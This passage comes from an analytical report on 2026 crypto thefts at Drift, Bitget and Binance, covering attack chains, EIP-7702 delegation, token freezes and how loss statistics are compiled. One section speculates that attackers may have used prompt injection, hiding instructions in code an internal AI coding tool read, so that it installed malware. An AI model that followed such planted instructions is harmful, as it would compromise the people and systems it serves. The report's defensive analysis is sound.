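A delay holds up repairs as well as thefts. If a developer discovers that a price feed is wrong or that a contract pays out too much, a 24-hour timelock leaves the fault in place for another day. The delay can even make matters worse, because thieves can find the fault by reading the pending fix on a public ledger. The Wormhole thief may have learned of that bridge's flaw from a fix that had been public for only a few hours. An exchange that lends money also has to respond to sudden price changes, which can make a sensible limit dangerous within a day. Blockaid's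 *$285M Gone* notes that Drift's council existed to act quickly in emergencies, so its zero timelock was not simply carelessness.

The usual answer is to let one or two people stop withdrawals immediately, but require a delay before anyone can install new code, appoint an administrator or raise a limit. If the service has a flaw, the team pauses it, publishes the fix and waits out the delay. Thieves can read about the flaw during that time, but they can't exploit it because the service is paused. Individual settings can work the same way. Lowering a withdrawal limit could take effect at once, while raising it would take a day. Under that rule, Drift could have responded quickly to a market crash, but the attacker could not have removed the limits on the afternoon of the theft.

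While a service is paused, customers cannot withdraw, and traders with borrowed money may be unable to add collateral or close a losing position. A thief or a disgruntled employee with the pause key could cause this on purpose, perhaps after betting that the exchange's token would fall. The damage is usually much smaller than the loss of all the deposits, and an automatic expiry can limit it, but a service that pauses at every false alarm will lose its customers. For some faults, waiting a day to make a fix may also keep customers locked out too long. A team could allow immediate changes when all its signers agree, though Bybit's experience suggests that unanimous approval adds little protection if the signers all check the transaction on the same web page.

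The pause also has to come before the money leaves. Drift paused its exchange more than two hours after the attacker's 12 minutes of withdrawals, so the pause did almost nothing to limit the main theft. Venus, a lending service, did better in a case that BingX's *Drift Protocol Hit by $285M Exploit, Spotlighting DeFi's "God Key" Risk* relays from Chainalysis. Its monitoring detected suspicious activity 18 hours before an attempted attack, and Venus suspended operations and froze the attacker's funds. Drift's attacker had also left traces days in advance, including the durable nonce accounts linked to council members, but those would have been much harder to recognize as the start of a theft than a pending request to replace the administrator.

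## Bitget and Binance, 2026: withdrawal systems that signed fraudulent orders

Bitget and Binance both used automated systems to sign withdrawals, and attackers got far enough inside each exchange to give those systems false orders. Unlike the thefts at Bybit and Drift, where people approved transactions they misunderstood, these thefts required no human approval. Bitget lost about $387 million in September 2026, and Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October.

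### How thieves used a security product to reach Bitget's withdrawals

A flaw in another company's security product exposed credentials and let the attacker into Bitget. The blockchain security firm SlowMist traced the attacker's access back to weeks before the theft. The attacker then forged withdrawal orders, which Bitget's systems signed without any private key leaving the exchange.

A signing program will sign forged orders if it checks only that they have the right format and came from the right machine. An attacker who controls the system that prepares the orders can then write one for 2,000 ether that no customer requested.

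The signing program could instead compare each order with a separate record of customers' requests and balances. This is like the proposal to compare a bridge's withdrawals with its deposits, which would have blocked the Nomad and Wormhole thefts. The comparison helps only if the attacker cannot also change the separate record, and an attacker with weeks of access has time to look for a way to do so.

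### Is a flaw in a security product a technical cause?

By the definitions used for the other thefts, the Bitget theft was an operational failure involving a supplier, as at Bybit. The attacker got in through a programming error in the supplier's product, so the theft could reasonably be called technical. But that product did not control Bitget's assets, and the error gave the attacker credentials rather than money.

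One objection is that almost every break-in uses a bug in somebody's software. If all those bugs count as operational, the category could include nearly every theft, and code flaws would look rarer than they are.

"Operational" seems the better label for the Bitget theft because stolen credentials were enough to produce a signed withdrawal. Even if the security product had been perfect, an employee could have leaked the same credentials. The attacker could still have forged the orders, and Bitget would still have signed them. At Cetus, by contrast, correct arithmetic would have left the thief with nothing to exploit, whatever the staff did. Classifying thefts by their first cause would move Bitget to the technical side, though its loss is small beside Binance's in the year's totals.

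The two kinds of flaw also need different safeguards. Cetus could have tested its own contract, but a customer can rarely examine a supplier's product as closely. The customer can still limit which systems the product reaches and make sure that no single set of credentials can create a withdrawal. Limiting access is harder with security products than with most software, because a program that checks every computer or stores everyone's passwords needs wide access. Such a product may keep out many thieves but give a more skilled thief a better way in.

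### From a tampered installer to a fake job interview

Binance published a post-mortem on 3 November, five days after the theft. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. The attack began in June, when an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on a Mac. According to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer A, was trying to install a popular AI coding tool.

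Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed all the related credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what Engineer A and several colleagues did. Changing the credentials could not undo that, and the attackers returned to Engineer A's machine in October.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, Engineer B, through a genuine job-hunting site. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an assignment, which the engineer put on a work computer.

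The assignment contained code that ran during setup. It replaced part of a legitimate developer tool with a malicious version that took commands from the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect it, and Greig reports that the attackers removed traces of the first infection.

Engineer B was poorly placed to raise the alarm, because employees who are interviewing elsewhere have good reason not to tell their employer that a test assignment behaved strangely. A security manager at the software company Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, says companies should expect staff to interview during working hours and should control what they can download and run. The manager acknowledges that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work.

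### What is known about the AI tool

On 20 October, the attacker used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, Engineer C. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

These reports describe misuse of the tool's access, not a fault in the AI model behind it. It remains unclear what Binance's staff used the tool for or how the attacker got from it to the other two machines.

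There are at least two plausible routes. The first depends on whether the AI coding tool could run commands on an engineer's computer, as many can. If it could, an attacker who took control of it could have sent commands to colleagues' machines. The model's behaviour would have played no part in this, since a conventional program for managing computers remotely would have worked just as well.

Alternatively, the attacker could have used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or code that the model would read while helping Engineer A. The model might have followed them and installed malware. A model better at ignoring such instructions might have prevented this. Binance rebuilt the access controls, which fits the first route somewhat better, but it also rebuilt the rest of the tool, so the repair does not show which route the attacker used.

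On either route, the tool gave someone with one engineer's laptop a way to reach two others. Engineers want an AI tool to have wide access because an assistant that cannot read the company's code or run its tests is much less useful. This access makes the tool a natural target for an attacker who has compromised one person and needs another's permissions. On the evidence so far, the AI tool's part in the theft counts as an operational failure, since Binance could have limited the tool's access without changing the model.

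### How a deployment token led to the signing service

The attacker found a token on Engineer A's machine that let its holder deploy containers on Binance's servers. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attacker logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and triggered a malicious script. The attacker could then submit withdrawals to the signing service from inside Binance's systems.

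The first transfers left between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC and came to almost $400 million. Greig reports that an alert about them prompted Binance to start investigating, but about $1.4 billion in bitcoin left next. The largest outflows, from Muncaster, Greig and Donnelly, were:

| Where the money was | What the attacker took | Approximate value | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets on XRP Ledger, Solana and Optimism | 233 million XRP, 970,500 SOL and 44 million OP | Almost $400 million | Ordinary transfers |
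| Bitcoin wallets | 18,270 bitcoin | $1.4 billion | Ordinary transfers |
| Tron wallets | 612.7 million USDT | $613 million | Ordinary transfers |
| Binance 14, the main Ethereum hot wallet | 167,464 ether and 63 other tokens | $2.53 billion | Delegation |
| An account that Binance 14 controlled | 823 million USDC | $823 million | Delegation |

These total about $5.8 billion. USDT is a dollar token issued by Tether. Delegation is an Ethereum feature that gave the attacker lasting control of Binance 14.

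### Did the attacker copy the keys?

The ledger shows that Binance's keys signed the transfers, but not whether the attacker had copied them, so analysts disagreed. Blockaid concluded that the attacker had a leaked copy of Binance 14's key, in a report that FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026) reproduced in Chinese. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no evidence that any key had leaked. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) likewise points to a compromise of the signing infrastructure.

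Binance has a reason to prefer its account, because if the keys had leaked, every wallet they controlled would still be unsafe, but the pattern of transfers supports it. The attacker took money from wallets on ten blockchains, most of it within about 20 minutes. A thief couldn't have done that with one copied key, but could have done it through a signing service with access to all the keys. Someone who had copied many keys could have made the same transfers, so the pattern makes Binance's account more likely but doesn't prove it.

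### How one signature gave away a whole wallet

Binance 14 was an ordinary Ethereum account, which normally makes one payment per signature. It held 64 assets, so emptying it that way would have taken 64 signatures, and Binance might have noticed before the attacker finished.

EIP-7702, a feature that Ethereum introduced in May 2025, offered a faster method. It lets the owner of an ordinary account sign an authorization that attaches a smart contract's program to the account, which the table calls delegation. Later calls to the account run that program with the account's own powers. Delegation has legitimate uses, such as making ten payments in one transaction. Derek Chiang, founder of the wallet software company ZeroDev, says in EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-7702 Lets Wallets Group Actions With Signed Authorization* (2026) that an attacker cannot set up a delegation without the account's key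 or a valid signed authorization.

Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* contrasts delegation, which covers everything an account controls, with the permissions crypto users grant more often, which let a contract move one kind of token up to a set amount.

The attacker's program accepted calls only from the attacker and sent the account's assets wherever the attacker chose. The attacker prepared for about 37 hours, starting with small withdrawals from a mixing service to pay transaction fees. They rehearsed on three wallets of their own and tested the final version of the code about four hours before the theft. All this was on the public ledger, but it contained no reference to Binance, so it would have been hard to recognize as a threat.

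The attacker needed only one authorization to take effect, but each had to contain the account's next transaction number, and Binance 14 was paying customers so often that the number kept changing. The attacker therefore obtained fifty signed authorizations with consecutive numbers, from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and submitted them together at 20:20:59 UTC. Number 18,914,809 matched. Onchain Diary says the batch used up all fifty numbers, but *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Donnelly and Tomlin, 2026) says only one authorization took effect.

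Three minutes and 24 seconds later, the attacker called the program. A single transaction moved about $2.53 billion and left exactly 1 ether behind. The attacker then used Binance 14 to empty the second account, which held USDC. That account accepted instructions only from Binance 14. This restriction was sensible, but it didn't protect the account once the attacker controlled Binance 14.

Tomlin is probably right that EIP-7702, the focus of many early accounts, was mainly a convenience for the attacker. Another Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, sent the attacker 28,005.6 ether in an ordinary transfer 24 seconds after the main sweep, and most other wallets also sent funds by ordinary transfer. If Binance's signing service had refused to sign delegations, an easy rule to write for a wallet that only makes payments, the attacker would have had to empty Binance 14 one asset at a time. This would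 have slowed the theft, but the attacker would still have taken the bitcoin and the USDT on Tron.

### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the transfers

Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals, but money continued to leave for hours. A suspension stops an exchange from processing its customers' requests, but it has no effect on a delegation, which the Ethereum network records and applies itself. The attacker therefore needed no further signatures from Binance for that wallet.

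The delegation would have lasted until the same key signed a new authorization to cancel it. Shutting down the signing service, a natural response to the break-in, would have stopped new fraudulent payments but left the delegation in force. The shutdown might also have made the delegation harder to cancel, because canceling it required a signature from Binance 14. Meanwhile, according to Donnelly, Binance's own operations kept sending money to the wallet.

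Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10:35 UTC on 30 October, almost 3 hours and 50 minutes after it took effect. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) also reports that the unauthorized withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. According to Greig, Binance admitted that it lost valuable time working out how to revoke access and authorizations during the attack. Binance could presumably have cancelled the delegation within minutes if it had prepared and rehearsed the steps in advance.

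A faster cancellation would have saved only some of the money, because most of it was gone by about 20:25. Binance had a better chance to limit the loss in the roughly 12 minutes between the end of the first transfers, at 20:09, and the delegation of Binance 14. If the signing service had stopped automatically after the first $400 million, Binance would have kept more than 90 percent of what it lost.

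An automatic stop can start a panic if it halts withdrawals when prices are crashing or customers fear that the exchange is failing, which is when they withdraw most urgently. Any limit would therefore have to allow for a very busy day. The exchange could also compare the total leaving each wallet with the total that customers had requested. The two should rise together in a real rush, but they did not on 29 October.

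### Which stolen assets could be frozen

Token issuers limited the loss far more than Binance's own controls did. Tether and Circle can block any address that holds their dollar tokens. According to TRM Labs timings cited in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, later said the total frozen was more than 1.567 billion USDT.

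Circle thus froze all the USDC taken from the account that Binance 14 controlled. Tether froze a smaller share of the stolen USDT. The attacker took about 1.6 billion USDT from Binance 14 and another 613 million on Tron, and Ardoino's figure is roughly 70 percent of that total. The difference may be partly due to luck, because the attacker left the USDC at the address that first received it.

Nobody can freeze ether or bitcoin, because they have no issuer. By TRM Labs' count, the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. That is more than twice as much ether as Binance 14 and Binance 16 lost, partly because the attacker was buying ether with tokens that an issuer could freeze. In one case the attacker exchanged $325 million in USDT for about $285 million in ether, a loss of 12 percent (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *Binance's $6.4B hack*).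 The attacker evidently accepted the $40 million loss so that Tether could not freeze the rest.

Arbitrum's security council, which had frozen ether after the KelpDAO theft, intervened again. Aave restricted new deposits and borrowing, which made it harder for the attacker to borrow against stolen tokens as the KelpDAO thief had done. The post-mortem put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the loss. Binance had put it at about $3 billion on 30 October, and TRM Labs put it at $2.7 billion.

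The hackers moved the rest quickly. Greig cites an Elliptic estimate that they used about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, sending money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Within two days, they had moved about $242 million out of Tron through services that exchange assets between blockchains, according to tracing that Onchain Diary later reported.

Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order, dated 18 November. Its lawyers, Gibson Dunn, served it by sending tiny amounts of bitcoin to about 23,500 addresses (Lyon, 2026, *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*). A court order cannot stop whoever holds the keys from moving the bitcoin, but it may deter exchanges and other companies from accepting the money. The headline overstates both the order's effect and the amount of bitcoin taken, which was about $1.4 billion.

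### Binance's promise to cover the loss

Binance promised on 30 October to use its Secure Asset Fund for Users and the company's own money to cover all losses. Reuters' *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) describes the fund as a $1 billion bitcoin reserve, so the fund could cover less than a sixth of the loss. A bitcoin reserve may also lose value when it is needed, because a large theft can lower the price of bitcoin.

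By early November, Binance said it had restored the backing for 98 percent of the affected assets. It had drawn on the user fund, its corporate treasury, and part of an insurance fund for its futures business. As Onchain Diary points out, this repaired the company's balance sheet but did not recover any stolen money. On 26 November, Binance said it had restored withdrawals except on a few networks under maintenance, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

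Customers therefore fared much better than Nomad's or Drift's, but this was because Binance was rich, not because its safeguards had worked. Most companies could not have absorbed an unrecovered loss of about $3.5 billion.

### How far the account has changed

The post-mortem explains why Binance initially blamed one laptop but soon reported several points of breach. The laptop Binance first suspected was probably Engineer A's, which held the deployment token, but the attacker had entered through Engineer B's.

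If Binance had acted on the first account alone, it might have replaced Engineer A's machine and left the original entry point open. It had already replaced the same engineer's machine in June, and the campaign continued.

The post-mortem is also preliminary, and Binance wrote it about itself. The company has hired a security firm to check the findings and recommend further changes. The firm's most useful disclosure would be what the signing service checked before it signed, because Binance mentions only "enhanced wallet-service risk controls" in its list of repairs. The firm could also explain how the AI tool gave access to other people's computers.

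### The FBI's attribution and North Korea's denial

The FBI and other US agencies attributed the theft to TraderTraitor on 31 October, two days after it happened, and the FBI published hundreds of the attacker's addresses. TRM Labs had reached the same conclusion from similarities with the Bybit theft. On 2 November, Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, called the accusation "absurd" and an attempt to "damage the international image of the DPRK".

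The denial offers no alternative explanation, and Reuters notes that North Korea routinely denies involvement in such thefts. The attribution looks strong, especially because the fake recruiter and malicious assignment match methods that US agencies had documented since 2022. But other criminals can copy published methods, so the resemblance alone would not prove the attribution.

### Fifty-seven attempts stopped

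Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. They included fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, altered browser extensions and malicious video-meeting software. If the October theft was the only other attempt, Binance stopped 57 out of 58, or 98.3 percent.

That is a good record by most standards, but it was nowhere near good enough. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 58 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is

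1 − (57/58)^58 ≈ 63 percent

To bring that chance down to 10 percent, Binance would have to let through only about one attempt in 550, instead of one in 58. Attackers who try more than once a week and learn from each failure will probably get through eventually.

The figure of 57 may also make Binance's defenses look better than they were. It covers only attempts that the company noticed, and it is not clear whether the infection of Engineer A's computer in June is among them. That infection could easily count as a success because Binance detected it and replaced the machine, but four months later the attackers used what they had learned from it.

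Better malware detection would still help, but a company that expects some laptops to be compromised also has to limit what an attacker can do with one. At Binance, the easiest way to do that was to restrict the deployment token. Requiring a second engineer, on a separate machine, to approve any new program in the wallet systems would have added a few minutes to each release. That engineer would have had to be someone other than the three whose machines the attacker had compromised by 29 October, and would have had to know what the program was for.

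## What the loss statistics show

The ten thefts were not a random sample, but several security companies keep much longer lists, covering hundreds of thefts a year. In all of these lists, code flaws account for at least half of the incidents. In most, operational failures account for more of the stolen money, but that result depends on a few very large thefts and on how each company labels them.

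### Five counts of the same six months

The security firm Blockaid verified 212 thefts in the first half of 2026, worth about $1.1 billion. It attributed about $789 million, or 74 percent of the money, to operational attacks, meaning those on credentials, private keys, signing systems, bridge infrastructure and backend systems (Unchained, 2026). Contract exploits were more common but took much less money.

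TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports a similar split, with operational compromises making up about 15 percent of incidents and 76 percent of losses. That works out to an average of roughly $24 million per operational theft and less than $2 million per contract exploit.

Three other companies published higher totals, partly because they counted more kinds of loss. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) includes scams and phishing. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, a report for the tracing firm Global Ledger (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), counts a theft of about $282 million from one bitcoin holder. Beosin (2026) appears to list the same theft, and also includes a $150 million "rug pull", in which an exchange's operators stole customers' money.

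| Compiler | Incidents | Total loss | Code flaws, share of incidents | Code flaws, share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion | Larger than the operational share | At most 26% |
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | 60% | At most 24% |
| CertiK | 344 | $1.32 billion | 59% | 12% |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | 224 | $1.32 billion | 67% | 40% |
| Beosin | 187 | $1.39 billion | 50% | 51% |

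The compilers broadly agree about the incidents but not about how much money was lost. Beosin's categories also add up to more than its total, so it must have counted some losses twice. A sixth count, from the bug-bounty company Immunefi, adds little because its totals match TRM Labs' exactly. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) gives them as 207 thefts and $972 million.

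### How much depends on a few thefts

Blockaid's $789 million and 74 percent imply a total of about $1,066 million. Drift and KelpDAO account for $577 million of it, and both were operational failures. Removing them, or adding the two big exchange thefts from later in the year, changes the operational share considerably:

| Thefts included | Operational losses | All losses | Operational share |
|---|---|---|---|
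| Blockaid's half-year | $789 million | $1,066 million | 74% |
| Without Drift and KelpDAO | $212 million | $489 million | 43% |
| With Bitget and Binance added | $7,536 million | $7,813 million | 96% |

TRM Labs' operational share is just as sensitive to the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. Without them, it falls from 76 percent to about 41 percent. The two companies' figures are therefore close mostly because both lists include these two thefts.

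The last row overstates the case because it adds up the two largest thefts of the autumn and leaves out the smaller ones. A full-year total is fairer. DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026), a public database, listed $8.86 billion in losses from 383 incidents in 2026 as of 6 December. The thefts from Binance, Bitget, KelpDAO and Drift make up about 83 percent of that total, so operational failures would account for at least that share even if every other theft came from a code flaw. Without Binance, the minimum falls to 39 percent.

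### What concentration does to an average

On 29 October, before adding Binance, DefiLlama listed 320 incidents for the year, with an average loss of $7.4 million. By 6 December the average was $23.1 million. Almost all of the increase came from one theft, so the typical theft had not tripled in size.

A share of losses is also an average, in which each theft counts in proportion to its size. One way to see how few thefts determine it is to calculate an effective number:

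effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one theft's share of all losses. Ten equal thefts would give 10. Blockaid's 212 thefts give fewer than seven, because Drift and KelpDAO are so large. DefiLlama's 383 incidents give fewer than two, because Binance accounts for 72 percent of the total. A year with hundreds of thefts is therefore not much more useful than a year with two for estimating a typical operational share.

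One theft also strongly affects the totals in DefiLlama's all-time list, which covers roughly the past decade. The list contains 1,391 incidents and $27.7 billion in losses, and the theft from the exchange Binance accounts for 23 percent of those losses. Adding it was the main reason the share lost from decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run on smart contracts, fell from 44 to 34 percent.

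Monthly figures are even less stable. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted 11 wallet compromises costing $207.6 million and 34 exploits costing $21.5 million in November 2026. The average wallet compromise cost about 30 times as much as the average exploit. But $133 million of the month's losses came from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which described unauthorized transfers from its own bank account. Losses outside the wallet category total only about $61 million, so CertiK must have counted the bank's loss as a wallet compromise. Without the bank, the ratio falls to about 12 to 1, and wallet compromises make up 55 percent of the month's losses instead of 77 percent.

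The median loss is steadier than the mean, but it reflects the size of the small thefts. TRM Labs reports a median of $219,000 and a mean of $4.7 million for the first half of 2026. A company could protect itself against a theft of typical size and still be ruined by a rare, much larger one.

### How one label changes the result

The KelpDAO theft shows how much classification matters. Blockaid treats it as operational, but at least one other compiler probably does not. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute $529 million to contract exploits, but the thefts outside their three largest total only about $478 million, so the category must include one of those three. They class the bitcoin holder's loss as phishing, which leaves KelpDAO or Drift. Beosin's $713 million for vulnerable contracts must also include one of these two.

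KelpDAO is the likelier of the two, since its contract released the money after accepting a false message, and nobody appears to have stolen the verifier's signing key. Drift fits more easily under social engineering or stolen authority. But BlockSec points out that KelpDAO's contract "executed as designed", and Chainalysis, quoted in Crypto News Australia's *April Sets Record for Crypto Hacks as Exploits Surge Past 20 Incidents*, called the theft "not a smart contract vulnerability". They are right by the definitions used here, because better contract code would still have followed a setting that required only one verifier.

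Blockaid attributes 74 percent of losses to operational failures. Reclassifying either the $292 million KelpDAO theft or the Drift theft alone as a code failure would cut that share to 47 percent, so how one theft is classified can determine whether operational failures account for most of the losses.

Narrower labels can mislead too. Traders Union reported a breakdown of losses in the second quarter of 2026 in which bridge exploits accounted for nearly half the money and private key theft for only 5.7 percent. But in the largest bridge case, KelpDAO, the verifier had signed for thieves who controlled its data, so the low figure for key theft doesn't show that key management hardly mattered. CertiK's categories are also hard to follow. It attributes its $445 million in wallet compromises mainly to KelpDAO and Drift, but those two thefts total $576 million.

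### The trend since 2022

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026), the most detailed study of causes, classifies 218 thefts worth $7.76 billion between January 2022 and 27 March 2026. It groups stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and attacks on voting systems as "human-vector" thefts, a category close to operational failure as defined in this report. These thefts account for 31.7 percent of the incidents but 49.6 percent of the losses.

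Ronin again shows that the operational share depends on how thefts are classified. Beyer describes it as a $624 million compromise of validators' keys, but gives only $502 million for all human-vector losses in 2022, so that total cannot include Ronin. Including it would raise the operational share for the whole period to about 58 percent. Beyer does include Beanstalk, which lost $181 million when an attacker borrowed enough votes to take control. The attacker needed nobody's credentials, so that theft is closer to the exploitation of a code flaw. Adding Ronin and removing Beanstalk would make the share about 55 percent.

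The yearly figures below also show what happens without the largest operational theft of each year (Ronin, Mixin, DMM Bitcoin and Bybit):

| Year | Total losses | Published operational share | Without the largest operational theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.91 billion | 17% (39% with Ronin included) | 22% |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion | 66% | 60% |
| 2024 | $1.08 billion | 75% | 64% |
| 2025 | $2.36 billion | 71% | 25% |

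The best evidence that operational failures usually cost more than technical ones comes from 2023 and 2024, when they account for most of the losses even without the largest case. The 2025 figure mainly reflects the Bybit theft, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. Beyer's data for 2026 put the operational share at only 25 percent, but they end five days before the Drift theft.

OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023) reports Chainalysis totals of $3.3 billion for 2021 and $3.8 billion for 2022, with more than 82 percent of the 2022 total coming from DeFi. In a later analysis, republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis put the 2025 total at more than $3.4 billion. It also put thefts from personal wallets in 2024 at $1.5 billion, or 44 percent of that year's total, which implies a total of about $3.4 billion.

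The total has been fairly steady, while the victims have changed. Some of this apparent change may come from better measurement, since Mariblock (2025) reports that Chainalysis had only recently become able to track thefts from personal wallets. Thefts from DeFi do not always exploit a code flaw, and those from Ronin, Drift and KelpDAO did not.

### Has the code improved?

According to Immunefi, DeFi lost $2.62 billion to theft in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025. The lower losses after 2022 may partly reflect developers getting better at writing and checking contracts, but the assets held in those contracts also fell. A better test of improvement is whether thieves took a smaller share of those assets.

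Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) put peak DeFi assets at more than $253 billion. Dividing Immunefi's figure for 2022 losses by that peak gives a loss rate of about 1 percent. The true rate was probably higher, because average holdings were below the peak. DeFi held roughly $150 billion in the spring of 2025, which makes that year's rate about 0.45 percent. CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* gives a similar 0.42 percent for both Ethereum and Solana in 2025, excluding centralized exchange failures. The rate seems to have fallen by at least half in three years.

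Part of that fall would be due to the absence of another theft like Ronin, and the improvement did not last into 2026. The audit firm QuillAudits, cited in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), counted $935 million in DeFi losses in the first half of the year. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) gives a May figure of $130 billion, apparently for the size of DeFi. Losses over the six months were therefore about 0.72 percent of the sector. Without the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, the rate would be about 0.28 percent, or 0.55 percent a year, which is close to the 2025 rate. The $130 billion figure is also low because many investors withdrew after the April thefts, which makes these rates higher.

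Pigi Finance's estimate is much higher. According to Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026), Pigi calculated that contract exploits take 3.37 percent of DeFi assets a year, excluding bridges and phishing. At that rate, a $130 billion sector would lose $4.4 billion a year, far more than Immunefi counted even in 2022. Perhaps Pigi averaged the rates of individual services, which would give a tiny project the same weight as a large one.

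The number of code exploits has not fallen with the losses. Beosin found 49 percent more contract incidents than a year earlier, though losses from them were flat, and CertiK found that a growing share of incidents hit contracts more than a year old. Beosin says attackers are using AI tools to search obsolete contracts for flaws, and that they mostly steal between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars.

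Beyer examined 23,818 findings from audits of code before its release. The share rated critical or high was 16.8 percent in 2023, 16.0 percent in 2024 and 15.0 percent in 2025, so serious errors seem to make up nearly the same proportion of the faults in the code developers submit. If released code has become safer, the most likely reason is that the projects holding the most money catch more of those errors in time. Even so, Cetus and Balancer alone lost the equivalent of half of Immunefi's total for DeFi losses in 2025.

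### Do attackers choose the easier route?

Chainalysis offers two explanations for low DeFi losses in 2024 and 2025: better security, and attackers moving to exchanges and personal wallets. Both could be true, since stronger contracts would give attackers a reason to go elsewhere. But to confirm that attackers moved, investigators would need to show that the same groups switched from code exploits to phishing.

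The largest group does not fit that pattern well. TRM Labs attributes $643 million of the losses in the first half of 2026 to North Korea and describes its thefts as infrastructure compromises. If all of that money belongs in the operational category, operational failures caused only about 29 percent of the remaining losses. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid attributes about $609 million to North Korean groups, which would raise that share to 39 percent. Much of the operational share therefore reflects the methods North Korean hackers prefer.

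North Korean hackers have preferred to target people rather than code for years. The joint US advisory of 2022 described fake job offers that installed malware, much like the approach to Binance's engineer in 2026. Chainalysis reports a recent change from placing North Korean workers inside crypto companies to impersonating recruiters, but both methods target people. There is little evidence here that better smart contracts drove these hackers away from attacking code.

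It may also be wrong to say that deceiving staff is easier than exploiting code. The group that robbed Drift prepared for months, while the Cetus thief exploited a code flaw without access to anyone's systems. Deceiving staff may suit a well-funded state because it can repeat the same method against many companies, while a code flaw usually works only on one contract and its copies. Someone working alone might reasonably look for code flaws instead.

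### Exchanges have money but little contract code

A centralized exchange holds billions of dollars behind private keys and ordinary servers. It has few smart contracts of its own to exploit, so its losses are nearly always operational. If exchanges hold a large part of the money, operational failures will account for most of the total losses even when contract code is no safer than key management.

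Data from the longer period strongly support this explanation. Beyer found that exchanges and bridges accounted for about 60 percent of losses but 21 percent of incidents. *Top 10 Crypto Hacks Total $5.7 Billion* (Okoth, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest thefts up to April 2026 were from exchanges or bridges. In Beyer's data, exchanges lost $2.28 billion. If we treat all of that as operational and remove it, operational failures account for 29 percent of the other victims' losses, or 40 percent with Ronin included. Code flaws may therefore have cost services built on smart contracts more than operational failures did.

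The location of the money accounts well for the losses at Bybit, Bitget and Binance, but it cannot explain the first half of 2026, when most of the operational losses came from Drift and KelpDAO, which both ran on audited smart contracts. Services with plenty of code to attack can also lose most of their money through a few privileged people or machines.

### Most of the compilers sell security

TRM Labs recommends its own screening products in the same report as its loss figures. Immunefi runs bug bounties and credits them, among other measures, with the fall in DeFi losses. Beyer works for Oak Security, an audit firm, although the finding that audits miss the main causes of loss does little to promote audits alone. These interests can affect which comparison a company puts first, but they do not make the numbers false.

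CertiK, for example, reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were 28 percent higher than a year earlier, after excluding the Bybit theft from the 2025 total. But it did not exclude KelpDAO, the largest theft of 2026. Without those two thefts, losses were about $1.02 billion in both periods.

Estimates of the share of losses from audited services vary just as widely. Halborn's *Breaking Down the Top 100 DeFi Hacks* (2025) found that audited services accounted for 10.8 percent of the value lost in the largest hacks from 2014 to 2024. Beyer puts the figure at 55 percent for 2022 to early 2026. The periods and samples differ, and the meaning of "audited" probably does too. Beyer counts Bybit as audited because outside specialists had reviewed its wallet contract, although no code review would have covered the web page used to deceive its signers. Neither figure shows whether audits reduce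 risk, because that would require knowing how many audited services were never robbed.

### What the data leave out

Nobody has a reliable count of thefts prevented. Immunefi says it has helped prevent more than $25 billion in losses, nearly as much as all the losses in DefiLlama's database. Immunefi paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, but thieves would not have found and used them all. Beyer cites an earlier study by Perez and Livshits in which automated tools flagged 23,327 contracts as vulnerable, but attackers had exploited fewer than 2 percent of them. There is even less data on operational failures, because few companies publish figures like Binance's count of 57 attempts stopped.

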